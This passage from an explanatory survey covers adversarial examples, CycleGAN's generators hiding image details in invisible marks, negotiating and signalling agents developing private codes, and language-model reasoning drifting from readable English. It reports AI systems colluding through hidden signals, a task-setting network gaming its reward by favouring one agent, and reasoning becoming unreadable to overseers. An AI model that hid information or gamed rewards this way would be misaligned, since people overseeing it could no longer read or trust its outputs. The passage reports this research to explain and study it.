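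E[min over δ of y·f(x + δ)] ≥ γ, for some γ > 0

The stripes are useful but not robust. Ordinary training does not distinguish robust features from non-robust ones, because the loss measures only how well the network predicts labels on unaltered images.

Ilyas and colleagues tested whether such patterns exist in real photographs by building training sets that look mislabelled. For example, they changed a photograph of a dog very slightly so that an ordinary trained network classified it as a cat. They then labelled it "cat", although people would still see a dog. After changing a whole training set this way, they trained a new network on it and tested the network on unaltered photographs with correct labels.

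One version of the experiment assigned each new label at random. Another used a fixed rule, such as labelling all dogs as cats and all cats as ships. The fixed rule is the harder test, because a network that relied on visible features, such as the shape of a dog, would learn to call dogs cats and would do worse than guessing on unaltered photographs. The table shows the accuracy on unaltered photographs from CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, and from a version of ImageNet with fewer and broader classes.

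| Training images | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered images, random labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered images, labels changed by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing on CIFAR-10 would score 10 per cent, so the new networks must have learned something from the invisible changes that also applies to ordinary photographs.

In a companion experiment, Ilyas and colleagues rebuilt the training images to keep mainly the features used by an adversarially trained network. A classifier trained on these images in the ordinary way resisted small changes fairly well. The vulnerability therefore depends on the data as well as the training method.

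The journal *Distill* published several replies. In one, *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) suspected that the small changes had also added faint traces of visible features to the images. In the random-label set, a linear classifier limited to robust features reached 23.5 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10, so leakage explains some of that result. Goh compares this with 88 per cent, but the original paper's matching figure for CIFAR-10 is 63.3 per cent. In the fixed-rule set, the same classifier's accuracy was 6.81 per cent, which is below chance, so leakage can't explain the main result.

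Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, trained a network on unaltered images that were all mislabelled, and it still did well on the original test set. He concluded that the earlier experiment with altered images was a special case of learning from another model's errors. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019), in *Discussion and Author Responses*, accepted the comparison but argued that it supports their view, because a model can learn from these errors only if they contain useful patterns. For example, if a first model wrongly labels green pictures as frogs, a second model trained on its labels learns to associate green with frogs, which is often correct.

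The most important correction came from *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (Nakkiran, 2019), which constructed adversarial examples that do not reflect any pattern in the data. These examples did not fool other networks, and new networks could not learn a good classifier from them. Engstrom and colleagues replied that they had never claimed that all adversarial examples come from useful features. The correction also supports their account's prediction that changes should carry over to other networks when they alter patterns those networks have also learned. Ilyas and colleagues had found further support for this prediction among five network designs. The designs that learned most from images altered to fool one network were also fooled most often by such images.

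A pattern that predicts labels in a dataset may not be a real property of the objects in it. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) raises this possibility and argues that deep learning needs a theory of artefacts. Good accuracy on more photographs from the same source cannot show whether an invisible pattern belongs to cats or to the way people photographed them, just as more test records from the same hospitals could not expose the asthma error.

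### Interference between stored features

A third explanation, unlike the first two, describes how the hidden layers represent these patterns. It attributes the errors to superposition, in which stored features overlap. Suppose 1,000 features each overlap with a "cat" feature by 0.03. If an altered image activates each of them by only 0.05, they add 1,000 × 0.03 × 0.05 = 1.5 to the "cat" reading, more than a fully active cat feature would. Ordinary images activate few features at once, so the interference is usually too small to affect the result.

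In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) tested whether superposition, the storing of more features than a network has hidden units, makes networks vulnerable to adversarial examples. They used small networks that had to store up to 100 features in 20 hidden units, and varied how often each feature occurred to control how many features a network stored. Networks with more superposition were generally more vulnerable, except for a dip where features were arranged in opposite pairs. Adversarial training reduced superposition.

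They could not control superposition directly in a full-sized classifier, so they trained sparse autoencoders on ResNet18, an 18-layer image classifier. The autoencoders rebuilt the activations more accurately when the classifier was more robust. They took this as a sign of less superposition, although it is an indirect measure. In the last group of layers, images altered by a strong attack activated an average of 351 autoencoder features, compared with 126 for clean images. A weaker attack raised the average only to 128.

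Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, made the prediction more exact. They gave small linear networks an artificial task in which the correct class was the one with the most evidence, and forced the evidence through a layer with fewer units than classes. They used the overlaps between classes to calculate which change should do the most damage. The changes found by an attack pointed in almost the same direction, with a similarity of 0.92 to 0.97. A perfect match scores 1 and random directions score 0. When the layer had a unit for every class, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples.

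The overlaps also predicted when an attack on one network would work on another. When the inputs were unrelated, separately trained networks arranged their features differently, and only 5 per cent of attacks transferred. Strong correlations in the inputs led the networks to nearly the same arrangement, and 98 per cent of attacks transferred.

Stevinson and colleagues then tested vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches. Making the network classify a truck as a car, for example, had the side effects that the overlaps between classes predicted, lowering the score for "horse" and raising the score for "ship". For CIFAR-10, the correlation between predicted and observed side effects was 0.89 when only two units fed the final classification, but 0.16 when there were ten, one for each class. The correlation also rose in networks without a narrow layer when a stronger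 penalty on large weights made them use fewer dimensions. Interference therefore explains the side effects well in compressed networks but poorly in less compressed ones. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is sufficient for adversarial vulnerability but not necessary.

Superposition does not seem to be the whole cause, because adversarial training can make a network more robust without reducing superposition. In *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025) used sparse autoencoders to estimate how many units a layer would need to represent its features without interference, and divided this by the number of units it has. Adversarial training could increase this ratio on simple tasks with plenty of capacity, but the ratio fell on harder tasks or in smaller networks. The ResNet18 result could fit this pattern, since ImageNet is a hard task.

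### Whether the explanations are compatible

These accounts mostly explain different parts of the problem, so all three could be true of the same network. Goodfellow and colleagues describe how many small changes add up to a large one. Ilyas and colleagues trace the problem to training, where the network learns fragile patterns because they lower the loss. Interference is a possible internal mechanism. A network might learn the faint stripes because they predict the label, store them in directions that overlap with other features, and reach the wrong answer when thousands of tiny changes add up.

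*Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (Elimadi, 2026) connects the last two accounts using a small network with 30 strong features and 70 faint ones. Adversarial training made the network drop exactly the 70 faint features at all four levels of sparsity tested, which reduced superposition. Ordinary training kept every feature at two of those levels. But the strong features were 30 times larger than the faint ones, so dropping a faint one adds about 900 times less squared error than dropping a strong one, and the results may not apply to photographs.

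Researchers disagree about where the fragility comes from. Ilyas and colleagues argue that a pattern is fragile because a small change to the image can reverse it. Stevinson and colleagues argue that the same feature can be robust in one network and fragile in another, depending on how its direction overlaps with those of other features. Their uncompressed networks had no adversarial examples, but their artificial task contained no faint patterns like those Ilyas and colleagues found in photographs. The logistic regression that confused 3s and 7s had no hidden layer to store overlapping features in, so interference between hidden features cannot be the only cause.

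Some of the confirmed predictions do not help to choose between the accounts. Each account explains why adversarial examples transfer between networks. Fragile patterns and superposition would both also explain why adversarial training usually lowers accuracy on ordinary images, since the network loses either useful patterns or storage space. Gorton and Lewis also offer their own explanation of the mislabelled images, suggesting that the invisible changes contain interfering combinations of useful circuits. A stronger test would change only the amount of superposition in a full-sized classifier and measure whether its robustness changed.

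### How robust classifiers are now

Researchers can make classifiers much more robust without settling why invisible changes mislead them. Adversarial training remains the main method. A common test is AutoAttack, a set of attacks that *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) describes as widely considered the most reliable benchmark. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, ranks ImageNet classifiers by their accuracy under AutoAttack when each pixel value can change by at most 4 steps out of 255. In early 2025, the best models correctly classified roughly 60 per cent of the attacked images and nearly 80 per cent of unaltered ones. Ordinary networks score close to zero under the same attack.

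Even the best of these classifiers therefore fail on many images that people would find easy. The 60 per cent figure is an upper limit on their robustness, because a stronger attack might succeed where AutoAttack fails, and the figure covers only changes of this kind and size. Greater robustness also does not necessarily make a network sort images as people do, as the title of *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) states. Sensitivity to invisible changes can also let one network pass information to another through a picture, as happened in CycleGAN, a system of two image translators trained together.

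## Two image translators that hid data in their pictures

CycleGAN translates pictures of one kind into another, such as horses into zebras or aerial photographs into street maps. Zhu, Park and colleagues designed it to learn without matching pairs of pictures, which are often expensive or impossible to collect (*Unpaired Image-to-Image Translation using Cycle-Consistent Adversarial Networks*, 2017). For example, it can learn from Monet's paintings and a separate set of landscape photographs, so nobody needs to photograph the scenes he painted as they looked in his day. Within a year, researchers found that one of CycleGAN's networks was passing details of each photograph to another in marks too faint for people to see.

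### Four networks and two conditions

A CycleGAN for maps contains two generators and two discriminators. Generator F turns an aerial photograph x into a map, written Fx, and generator G turns a map y into a photograph, written Gy. One discriminator learns to distinguish real maps from F's maps, and the other learns to distinguish real photographs from G's. The generators train against the discriminators, so each generator's loss falls when the corresponding discriminator classifies its output as real.

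These losses alone can't make F draw the right place. F could turn each photograph into a convincing map of some other town, and its maps as a set would look just as real. Zhu and colleagues therefore added a requirement based on an analogy with language: translating a sentence from English to French and back should return the original sentence. Training then aims at two conditions:

1. F's maps look like real maps, and G's photographs look like real photographs.
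2. Translating an image and then translating it back returns the original, so GFx = x and FGy = y.

The cycle-consistency loss measures how far the networks are from meeting the second condition:

L = E‖GFx − x‖₁ + E‖FGy − y‖₁

E is again the average over images, and ‖·‖₁ adds up the absolute differences between pixel values. Zhu and colleagues gave this loss ten times the weight of the discriminators' losses. They hoped the loss would force F to draw a road wherever the photograph showed one, because G could not otherwise restore the road.

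People mistook CycleGAN's maps for real ones in 23 per cent of trials, compared with no more than 3 per cent for any of the four competing methods. Zhu and colleagues also found that the reconstructed photographs were often close to the originals, even though photographs contain much more variety than maps. They reported this as a finding about reconstruction quality and did not investigate where the extra detail came from.

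### Roof details that disappeared and came back

Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler (2017) investigated this in *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography* (steganography means concealing one message inside another). They trained CycleGAN on about 1,000 aerial photographs and 1,000 maps, then gave F a photograph that was not in the training data, showing a white roof with a pattern of black dots. F's map showed the roof as plain grey, yet G's reconstruction from that map had all the dots in the right places. The same thing happened with nearly every photograph they tried, and with other kinds of picture.

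The grey area was not really plain. When Chu and colleagues zoomed in and increased the contrast around each pixel, they found a fine texture that a real map did not have under the same treatment. To test whether G was using this texture, they added random noise z to the map and measured how much the reconstruction changed:

V = E‖G(Fx + z) − GFx‖₁

The damage was already close to its maximum when the noise reached three brightness steps out of 256. Saving the map as a JPEG, a format that discards some fine detail, also destroyed the reconstruction. But noise smoothed so that neighbouring pixels changed together did very little harm. The details must therefore lie mostly in tiny differences between neighbouring pixels, not in the map's visible roads and blocks.

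Another experiment examined how the code represents an object. Chu and colleagues edited a tree onto a grass field in the photograph, ran F, and subtracted the original map from the new one. The difference, Δ′, was what F had added to the map because of the tree. They did the same with a tree in another spot to get Δ″. When they added both differences to the original map, G produced a photograph with both trees and no unexpected marks:

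G(Fx + Δ′ + Δ″) ≈ GFx + (first tree) + (second tree)

The code is therefore roughly additive for small changes. Δ′ extended far beyond the tree, although G still drew the tree when the researchers masked the distant pixels. The code also has no fixed pattern for "tree", because adding Δ′ to an entirely different map did not always produce a tree and sometimes produced stray marks.

### Many photographs for one map

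Counting the possible photographs shows why training would produce such a code. Suppose a map shows ten buildings as grey blocks, and each real roof is either white or dark. 2¹⁰, or 1,024, different photographs fit that map. G gives one output for each input, so if F turned all these photographs into an identical map, G would return the same photograph every time and be right about at most one. For G to recover them all, F must produce 1,024 different maps, even though the correct map is the same for all of them.

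The discriminator discourages visible differences, but invisible ones can still hold a lot of data. A colour image of 256 by 256 pixels has 196,608 values. If each can go up one brightness step, go down one, or stay the same, the changes can carry about 39 kilobytes, roughly the size of a compressed photograph with those dimensions.

The cycle-consistency loss cannot distinguish a hidden code from a good translation. It compares x with GFx, the result of applying F and then G, and does not constrain how the image in between carries the information. Any F and G that undo each other score perfectly, even if they do so through a code that only G can read. Chu and colleagues warned more generally that builders should be careful with any loss that applies to a composition of networks, because one network may exploit another's sensitivity to tiny changes.

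### How the two generators came to fit each other

Both generators had to change for the code to work. A simplified model with one roof shows how training could produce both changes. Let r be 1 for a white roof and −1 for a dark one. F shifts the map's grey by δ·r, and G multiplies any shift it receives by k to get the roof's brightness. The reconstruction is k·δ·r, so the error is |1 − kδ|. If k and δ start small and positive, raising k reduces the error at a rate of δ, and raising δ reduces it at a rate of k. Even a faint mark from F therefore leads training to increase G's amplification, which in turn leads training to strengthen the mark. The discriminator keeps δ small, so k must be large. With δ = 0.01, the error reaches zero at k = 100.

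Training adjusts the real networks in a similar way. The backward pass starts from the error in the reconstructed photograph and runs through G into F, changing F's weights so that its maps help G reconstruct the photograph more accurately. Chu and colleagues point out that an attacker searching for adversarial examples, the invisible changes that mislead image classifiers, solves nearly the same problem. To demonstrate this, they adjusted an arbitrary map until G produced a photograph they had chosen. The adjusted map looked the same as the original. The adjustment needed shrank as training went on, which they took as evidence that G was "cooperating" by becoming easier to influence.

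Someone who inspected either generator alone would probably have missed the hidden data. F's maps look right, and their faint texture could pass for ordinary imprecision in a generated image. G produces plausible photographs from real maps, which contain no code. A tester might find that G is very sensitive to small changes in its input, but so are many image networks. The texture carries information about roofs and trees only because G uses it to reconstruct them.

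### What the experiments left unexplained

Chu and colleagues found where the signal lies and why it lowers the loss, but they did not find the internal mechanism. They changed only the photograph or the map, which are the inputs and outputs of the two networks, and did not examine the hidden layers. Their experiments do not show which units in F encode the signal, which units in G decode it, or why one tree affects pixels so far away.

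The counting argument may not fully explain why training produces hidden codes either. In *Adversarial Self-Defense for Cycle-Consistent GANs*, Bashkirova, Usman and Saenko (2019) trained CycleGAN on computer-generated videos of two actors performing the same actions with the same background and lighting. Each frame of one actor matches a single frame of the other, so a perfect translation has no extra detail to hide. The reconstructions were still about six times as sensitive to noise as those of a CycleGAN trained with noise, which they interpret as a sign of hidden data. This evidence is indirect, because training with noise would probably make any network less sensitive to it. But if they are right, a hidden code can appear even when the task does not require one, perhaps because it is easier to learn than a correct translation.

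### Attempts to remove the signal

Chu and colleagues suspected that CycleGAN would translate better if it could not hide data. In an example of this problem from Bashkirova and colleagues, CycleGAN had to turn street scenes from a video game into maps that label each pixel as road, car, building and so on. It labelled one car as part building and part tree, then reconstructed the car perfectly from the wrong labels.

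They tried two remedies. One adds random noise to the translated image during training, before the other generator receives it, so that a faint code no longer helps that generator reconstruct the original. The other adds a "guess discriminator", which receives an original image and its reconstruction in random order and learns to pick out the reconstruction. An ordinary discriminator's task is harder because it is never given a real and a generated version of the same scene.

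To measure the hidden data, they replaced each pixel in a translated image with the nearest colour that real maps use. This erases a faint code but leaves the visible map nearly unchanged. The rise in reconstruction error shows how much the network had relied on the code. In the table, lower values are better for the first two measures and higher values are better for accuracy.

| Task and training | Rise in error after recolouring | Sensitivity to noise | Label accuracy |
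|---|---|---|---|
| Street scenes, ordinary CycleGAN | 27.4 | 446.9 | 22.6% |
| Street scenes, with noise | 9.2 | 94.2 | 24.0% |
| Street scenes, with guess discriminator | 11.4 | 212.6 | 23.7% |
| Aerial photographs, ordinary CycleGAN | 21.8 | 251.2 | 23.3% |
| Aerial photographs, with noise | 12.3 | 222.2 | 24.2% |
| Aerial photographs, with guess discriminator | 7.5 | 235.4 | 24.1% |

Both remedies cut the reliance on hidden data by 44 to 67 per cent, but raised accuracy by only about one percentage point. A network trained on matching pairs reached 40.4 per cent accuracy on the street scenes and 30.1 per cent on the aerial photographs. Hiding data was therefore only a small part of what kept CycleGAN from translating well, at least on these tasks. The comparison is slightly imperfect because all the repaired versions except the noise version for aerial photographs, which used the same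 weights as the ordinary version, gave the cycle-consistency loss a lower weight.

Corrupting the image does not always stop a network from hiding data in it. Gao, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *High-Fidelity and Arbitrary Face Editing*, studied StarGAN, in which a single generator makes an edit and later reverses it. When they used it to add glasses to a face, the wrinkles and moles vanished, and when they used it to remove the glasses, the wrinkles and moles returned. If they requested a different edit to the altered picture, the generator tended to return the original face instead. They tried blurring, flipping and rotating the edited pictures during training, but the generator still met the cycle condition without showing the details. It helped to pass the input's fine detail directly to the generator's later layers and to add a discriminator that checks fine detail, so that wrinkles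 could be visible in the edited face.

Chu and colleagues had proposed something similar for maps, a fourth image channel alongside red, green and blue to hold whatever a map cannot show. *StegoGAN* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) built a version of this inside the networks. Its example runs in the opposite direction, from maps to photographs and back. Photographs lack the place names printed on maps, yet CycleGAN-type models can recover the right names from photographs that look normal. StegoGAN learns to mark the features that have no counterpart in a photograph and sends them directly to the other generator. It also adds noise to the photograph to disrupt any code hidden there.

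StegoGAN also reduced a related problem, in which a generator adds features that are missing from the original image because they are common in the images it is trained to imitate. Wu and colleagues trained the models to imitate a set of brain scans, 60 per cent of which showed tumours, then tested them on scans of healthy people. A tumour detector flagged 21.9 of every 10,000 pixels in CycleGAN's scans, compared with 1.1 in StegoGAN's. On French maps, the share of pixels close to the correct colour rose from 58 to 75 per cent. These figures measure added features and accuracy, so they are only indirect evidence about hidden data.

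### Hidden signals between other networks

Some builders deliberately train one network to hide an image inside another image and a second network, the decoder, to recover it. In *Your Secrets Are Showing*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) compared 11 such systems and found that most, like CycleGAN, put the hidden image mainly into fine detail. When they applied the decoder from one system, HiNet, to pictures made by the other ten, it recovered rough but often recognisable images without further training. On one test set, an image-recognition model used these images to pick the right original from thousands of candidates 65 per cent of the time for the most readable system and 0.6 per cent for one of the least readable.

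Separately trained pairs can therefore arrive at partly similar codes, and other networks may be able to decode a code that two networks develop together. Liu and colleagues' analysis of the decoder's internal responses suggests that it detects patterns common to many hiding systems. But the systems they studied were explicitly designed to hide data and did not include CycleGAN, so it is unclear whether an outside decoder could recover the dots on the roof from F's map.

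Networks trained together may also exploit information that does not pass through a picture. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of unexpected results from machine learning, classes CycleGAN's behaviour as collusion and describes a similar case involving PAIRED, a training method for agents that learn from rewards. In PAIRED, one network sets tasks for two agents, and its reward is the first agent's score minus the second's. The aim is to find tasks that are possible but difficult for the second agent. When PAIRED's developers tried it on simulated robots, the task-setting network appeared to recognise which agent it was dealing with, making the task easier for the first and pushing harder against the second. This raised its reward without teaching the second agent anything useful. The developers never fully established how it told the agents apart. The agents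 may have begun to move differently, so that a robot's position revealed which agent was controlling it. The first agent might also have learned to return to positions that the task-setting network could recognise.

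## Negotiating and signalling agents that developed private codes

CycleGAN's generators passed hidden data to each other in pictures, but networks that train together can also develop private codes out of ordinary words. The best-known case is a pair of negotiating agents built by Facebook researchers in 2017. The researchers knew why the agents had drifted away from English and had already published a remedy when news reports claimed that the company had shut them down in alarm. It is much less clear what the agents' messages meant, or whether they meant anything, and studies of simpler agents show why this is hard to determine.

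### A bargaining game

In *Deal or No Deal?*, Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017) set out to build agents that could bargain with people in English. In their game, two players see the same five to seven books, hats and balls and must agree on how to divide them. Each player has private values for the objects, totalling 10 points, and the researchers chose these values so that the players could not both score 10. The players exchange messages and then separately enter the deal they think they have made. If the entries conflict, both score zero. They may also give up after ten turns, in which case both score zero.

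The researchers first trained a network to imitate people. They collected 5,808 negotiations between paid volunteers and trained the network to predict each next word. The resulting agent wrote fluent English but gave in too easily. They therefore continued with reinforcement learning, in which the agent practised against another agent and its own score served as the reward. Each word t that the agent had written received a share of the credit, roughly

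0.95^(T − t) × (r − μ)

Here r is the agent's score, μ is its average score so far, and T is the length of the dialogue. If the agent scores 8 when its average is 6, its last word gets a credit of about 2, and a word 20 places earlier gets about 0.7. Training then makes each of those words more likely in similar situations, whether or not it helped win the deal.

### Why the agents drifted from English

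When the researchers updated both agents in this way, the agents stopped writing grammatical English. One wrote "i can i i everything else", followed by a row of full stops. The other replied "balls have zero to me to me to me", and went on repeating "to me".

The private codes arose because the reward depended only on the deal. Suppose the agents need only three words, for books, hats and balls. There are six ways to assign the words to the objects, including the English one, and all six lead to the same deals and the same reward if both agents adopt the same assignment. If one agent starts to use "hat" for a ball, the other can learn to interpret it that way without reducing their reward.

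Holding one agent fixed prevents the pair from shifting the meanings of words together. If the fixed agent has learned English from people, it will hand over a hat when its partner asks for a "hat", so a partner that means a ball gets the wrong object and a lower score. Lewis and colleagues held one agent fixed, and also made one update on the human dialogues after every four reinforcement-learning updates.

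The remedies reduced the drift but did not remove it. Perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts what people write, rose from 5.47 to 5.86 after reinforcement learning. It is roughly the number of equally likely words the model is choosing between. The researchers caution that the rise may partly reflect a different bargaining strategy rather than worse English. Even so, Lewis's slides about the project, *Deal of No Deal?*, list divergence from human language as a drawback of the method.

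An agent can also learn to exploit a fixed partner's weaknesses. The trained agent beat the imitation agent by 7.1 points to 4.2, but it lost to people, 4.3 to 5.0. It tended to rephrase the same demand every turn, which worked well on the fixed partner, but people often preferred getting nothing to accepting the demand.

### The shutdown story

In late July 2017, the garbled dialogue became international news. The Register's *Facebook pulls plug on language-inventing chatbots?* (2017) collected some of the coverage, in which a British newspaper asked "Are machines taking over?" and an Australian broadcaster referred to an "artificial intelligence emergency".

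Mike Lewis, the project's lead author, told the fact-checking site Snopes, "There was no panic, and the project hasn't been shut down." The team wanted bots that could talk to people, so it stopped the experiments in which the bots didn't use English as people do and changed the training. In a post that BOOM, an Indian fact-checking site, dates to 31 July, Lewis's colleague Dhruv Batra likewise distinguished between changing an experiment's parameters and unplugging an AI.

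The dates support them, because Facebook had announced the work on 14 June and explained then that updating both agents led them away from human language, so the researchers had held one of them fixed. The supposed emergency shutdown was a design choice that the company had described more than six weeks earlier.

### What the messages meant

The reward explains why the agents were free to stop using normal English, but not what "to me to me to me" meant. It is equally compatible with an efficient code, a clumsy one, or harmless noise.

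Batra suggested that repetition might work as a count, so that saying a word five times could mean wanting five copies of an item. This can't be literally true of the published dialogue, because some messages repeat "to me" eight times and the game never had more than seven objects. Those messages also end on a stray "to", as if a length limit had cut them off. The repetition might instead be a by-product of training, since a successful deal reinforces useless words along with useful ones.

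The messages may still have carried some information. Language Log's *balls have zero to me to me to me to me*, a linguist's blog post, quotes a report in *The Atlantic* that such conversations sometimes ended in successful deals. But an agent can reach a deal without understanding its partner if it has learned which divisions the partner usually accepts. One could tell these possibilities apart by replacing an agent's messages with messages from other negotiations and seeing whether the deals got worse. The researchers' published accounts describe no such test, understandably, since they aimed to restore English rather than decode its replacement.

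### When codes have parts with meanings

Signalling games make it easier to test what a code means. One agent knows something that another needs, and the two must learn to communicate it using symbols that start with no meaning. *Natural Language Does Not Emerge 'Naturally' in Multi-Agent Dialog* (Kottur, Moura and colleagues, 2017) used a world of 64 objects, one for each combination of four colours, four shapes and four styles. An answering agent sees an object, and a questioning agent must find out two of its properties, such as colour and shape, by sending two symbols and receiving two in return. Both agents get the same reward, which depends only on whether the final guess is right.

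The researchers wanted to know when the agents would develop a compositional code, in which each symbol has its own meaning and can be combined with others to describe new things. They trained the agents on 80 per cent of the objects and tested them on the rest. They varied the number of symbols and whether the answering agent could remember the previous round. The table shows how often the questioning agent got both properties right.

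| Questioner's symbols | Answerer's symbols | Answerer has memory | Training objects | New objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 64 | Yes | 100% | 25.6% |
| 3 | 12 | Yes | 100% | 38.5% |
| 3 | 4 | No | 100% | 74.4% |

When each agent had 64 symbols, the answering agent mostly ignored the questions and used its two symbols together to identify the whole object. For example, both (14, 31) and (40, 1) stood for a red, filled triangle. The code usually failed on new objects because they had no assigned pair.

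The agents had twelve answer symbols, enough for one per property value in their world. Two answers from twelve symbols allow 144 combinations, but each question requires only 16. The agents used the spare combinations to develop a code in which the second answer had no meaning without the first.

A compositional code appeared only when the researchers limited the answering agent to four symbols and erased its memory between rounds. The agent could no longer tell which round it was in, so its answer could depend only on the object and the current question. The questioning agent used X to ask about colour, and the answer 1 to that question always meant blue. Even so, the agents failed on about a quarter of new objects, mostly because the answering agent gave a wrong answer to the right question.

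Agents using any of the three codes earned perfect scores in training, so researchers could not tell from the reward or the agents' success which kind of code they had learned. Kottur and colleagues could read the codes because the game was tiny. In the smallest version, they had only 3 × 3 × 4 × 4 = 144 possible dialogues to sort by meaning. Sorting every possible dialogue isn't feasible when agents exchange free-form messages of 20 words.

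### Agents that communicated about noise

A code can also look meaningful to people when it isn't. Bouchacourt and Baroni (2018), in *How agents see things*, rebuilt an earlier game that used photographs of 463 kinds of thing, such as beavers and bayonets. A sender sees two photographs of different things, one marked as the target, and sends one of 100 symbols. A receiver sees the same two photographs in random order and must pick the target. The agents receive each photograph as the 4,096 activations of one of the last layers of a pretrained image classifier, rather than as pixels.

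The trained agents picked the right photograph essentially every time. When Bouchacourt and Baroni replaced the photographs' activations with random numbers, the agents still succeeded 95 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. This suggests that their symbols did not mean things like "beaver".

Random numbers don't depict objects, so the code can work without referring to any. In a hypothetical code, one symbol might mean "the target has the larger value on measurement 7" and another "the target has the smaller value". Two photographs of different things will nearly always differ on measurement 7, and so will two lists of random numbers, so this code would win the game on both.

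The noise test alone doesn't prove that the agents used a code like this on photographs. They could have relied on objects when the images contained them and on something else when they didn't, so it is important to compare the agents' hidden layers. Bouchacourt and Baroni calculated how similar each pair of photographs was in the sender's hidden layer, then did the same for the receiver's hidden layer and for the original activations. If two networks represent the same photographs as similar, their lists of similarities will correlate.

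In the 96 of 100 training runs that succeeded, the sender's and receiver's lists had an average correlation of 0.98 with each other, but each had a correlation of only 0.33 with the input. In the four failed runs, the agents' lists were less like each other, with a correlation of 0.39, and stayed closer to the input. The successful agents' lists had therefore become more alike while moving away from the input, which did group photographs by what they showed. The similarity between two photographs of avocados fell from 0.82 in the input to −0.27 in the sender, while the similarity between photographs of a cabin in a field and a telephone rose from 0.02 to 0.94.

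On average, photographs of the same kind of thing became less alike in the sender's hidden layer. This also rules out the more benign explanation that the agents merged all dogs into one category because they never had to tell one dog from another, since merging would have made those photographs more alike.

Giving the receiver different photographs of the same two things, such as another beaver and another bayonet, helped only a little, though it should have forced the agents to base their signals on the objects. Nineteen of 100 runs succeeded, and the agents' internal representations again matched each other much better than they matched the input. The best run still scored 87 per cent on noise.

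In another test, the researchers swapped which of two noise inputs was the target, and the sender's preferred symbol changed in over 99 per cent of cases. They take this as evidence that the sender compares the two inputs rather than describing only the target. The evidence is weak, because a sender that described only the target would also change its symbol when the target changed. Keeping the target and replacing the other input would have separated the two explanations.

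Bouchacourt and Baroni give good evidence that the symbols did not stand for objects, but they did not find out what the symbols did stand for, and they call the properties behind the code "inscrutable". *The emergence of visual semantics through communication games* (2021) argues that this result should not be very surprising, since an easy way to win such games is to compute a hash, a short value that distinguishes images without describing them. *Mutual influence between language and perception in multi-agent communication games* (2021) adds that when a fixed classifier prepares the images, the experiments test how the code relates to the classifier's output, not how agents would learn to see for themselves.

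### Drift in current language models

Joint training can still push language models away from English unless the training constrains them. Sarkar, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models for Social Deduction with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trained models to play a version of *Among Us*, a game in which a ship's crew must work out through discussion which player is secretly killing them. The training rewarded messages that moved other players' beliefs towards the real culprit, and any shared code could do that. The researchers therefore penalised models for straying too far from the original model's word probabilities. With a suitable penalty, the models learned to accuse suspects and cite evidence in English. When the penalty was too weak, they abandoned natural language within a few rounds of training and produced random tokens.

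A technical fault in training can also make a model drift from normal language, without any private code developing. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) trained models on games of cooperation and betrayal, and some of the unsuccessful runs showed this drift. The paper attributes it to a mismatch between the probabilities recorded when a model wrote its text and those used to train it. The resulting updates damaged the model, which often stopped following the required format. Anyone who saw only the odd text could have mistaken it for a new language.

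Models can also develop a shared code without changes to their weights. In *Communication between Frozen Large Language Models via Prompt Optimization* (2026), two different language models played a signalling game while the researchers' procedure adjusted only their prompts. In some versions of the game, they developed a code that had a separate message for each object and also worked for objects they had not encountered during play. Carmeli, Paradise and colleagues (2026) found in *Investigating the Development of Task-Oriented Communication in Vision-Language Models* that models that process both images and text can develop protocols that people and outside models struggle to interpret. *SCARCE* (2026), however, analysed the private reasoning of language models that negotiated with one another over many rounds and found that their phrasing barely changed.

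The clearest signs of drift in the most capable current models come from training without a partner. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and reinforcement learning often rewards only the final answer. The reasoning can then drift from English, as the Facebook agents' messages could, because only the model itself needs to be able to use it to earn the reward. Sullivan and Koller (2026) prove in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* that this kind of training sets no upper limit on drift, whereas training on a fixed set of worked examples does.

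They also used reinforcement learning and, separately, worked examples to train three small models on school mathematics problems, then tested whether other models could guess the final answer from part of the written reasoning. For two of the three, reasoning learned through reinforcement was harder to follow. Separate reinforcement runs of the same model were also worse at guessing answers from each other's reasoning than runs trained on worked examples were, which suggests that each run had drifted in its own direction. The third model showed almost no extra drift, perhaps because it could already solve many of the problems and had less new behaviour to learn. That explanation is tentative because the test covered only three models and one dataset.

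Sullivan and Koller go further and claim that limiting drift always limits reward. Their proof depends on defining drift to include a model's answers as well as its reasoning. If people get 10 per cent of answers wrong, a model's measured drift grows without limit as its error rate approaches zero, even if it writes plain English. They acknowledge that the drift in the proof can come entirely from the answers, but argue that a model would be using words in a new sense if it wrote human-like but mistaken reasoning and then gave correct answers to problems people cannot solve. This is plausible for very hard problems, but the theorem does not show that readable reasoning must reduce performance on ordinary ones.

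There is some direct evidence that models perform worse when their text is made readable. According to Sullivan and Koller, the developers of DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a Chinese reasoning model that mixed English and Chinese, found that penalising the mixture made the text more readable but lowered performance. Sullivan and Koller also cite a 2025 study by Jose, which removed the unreadable passages from the reasoning of leading models and found that the models did considerably worse. The accounts of the Facebook agents report no intervention of this kind. Jose's result suggests that the strange text contributes to the answers, but it does not show what the text means.

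## X-ray classifiers that read the hospital and the patient's race

A chest X-ray classifier estimates how likely a patient is to have a disease, but its output does not show what in the image led to the estimate. Some classifiers rely on shortcuts, which are patterns that predict the right answer in the training data but are not what the builders meant the network to use. For example, a classifier may identify the hospital that took the X-ray and rate all of that hospital's patients as more likely to have pneumonia. Networks can also recognise a patient's recorded race from an X-ray, and nobody has fully explained how.

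### A pneumonia classifier that identified the hospital

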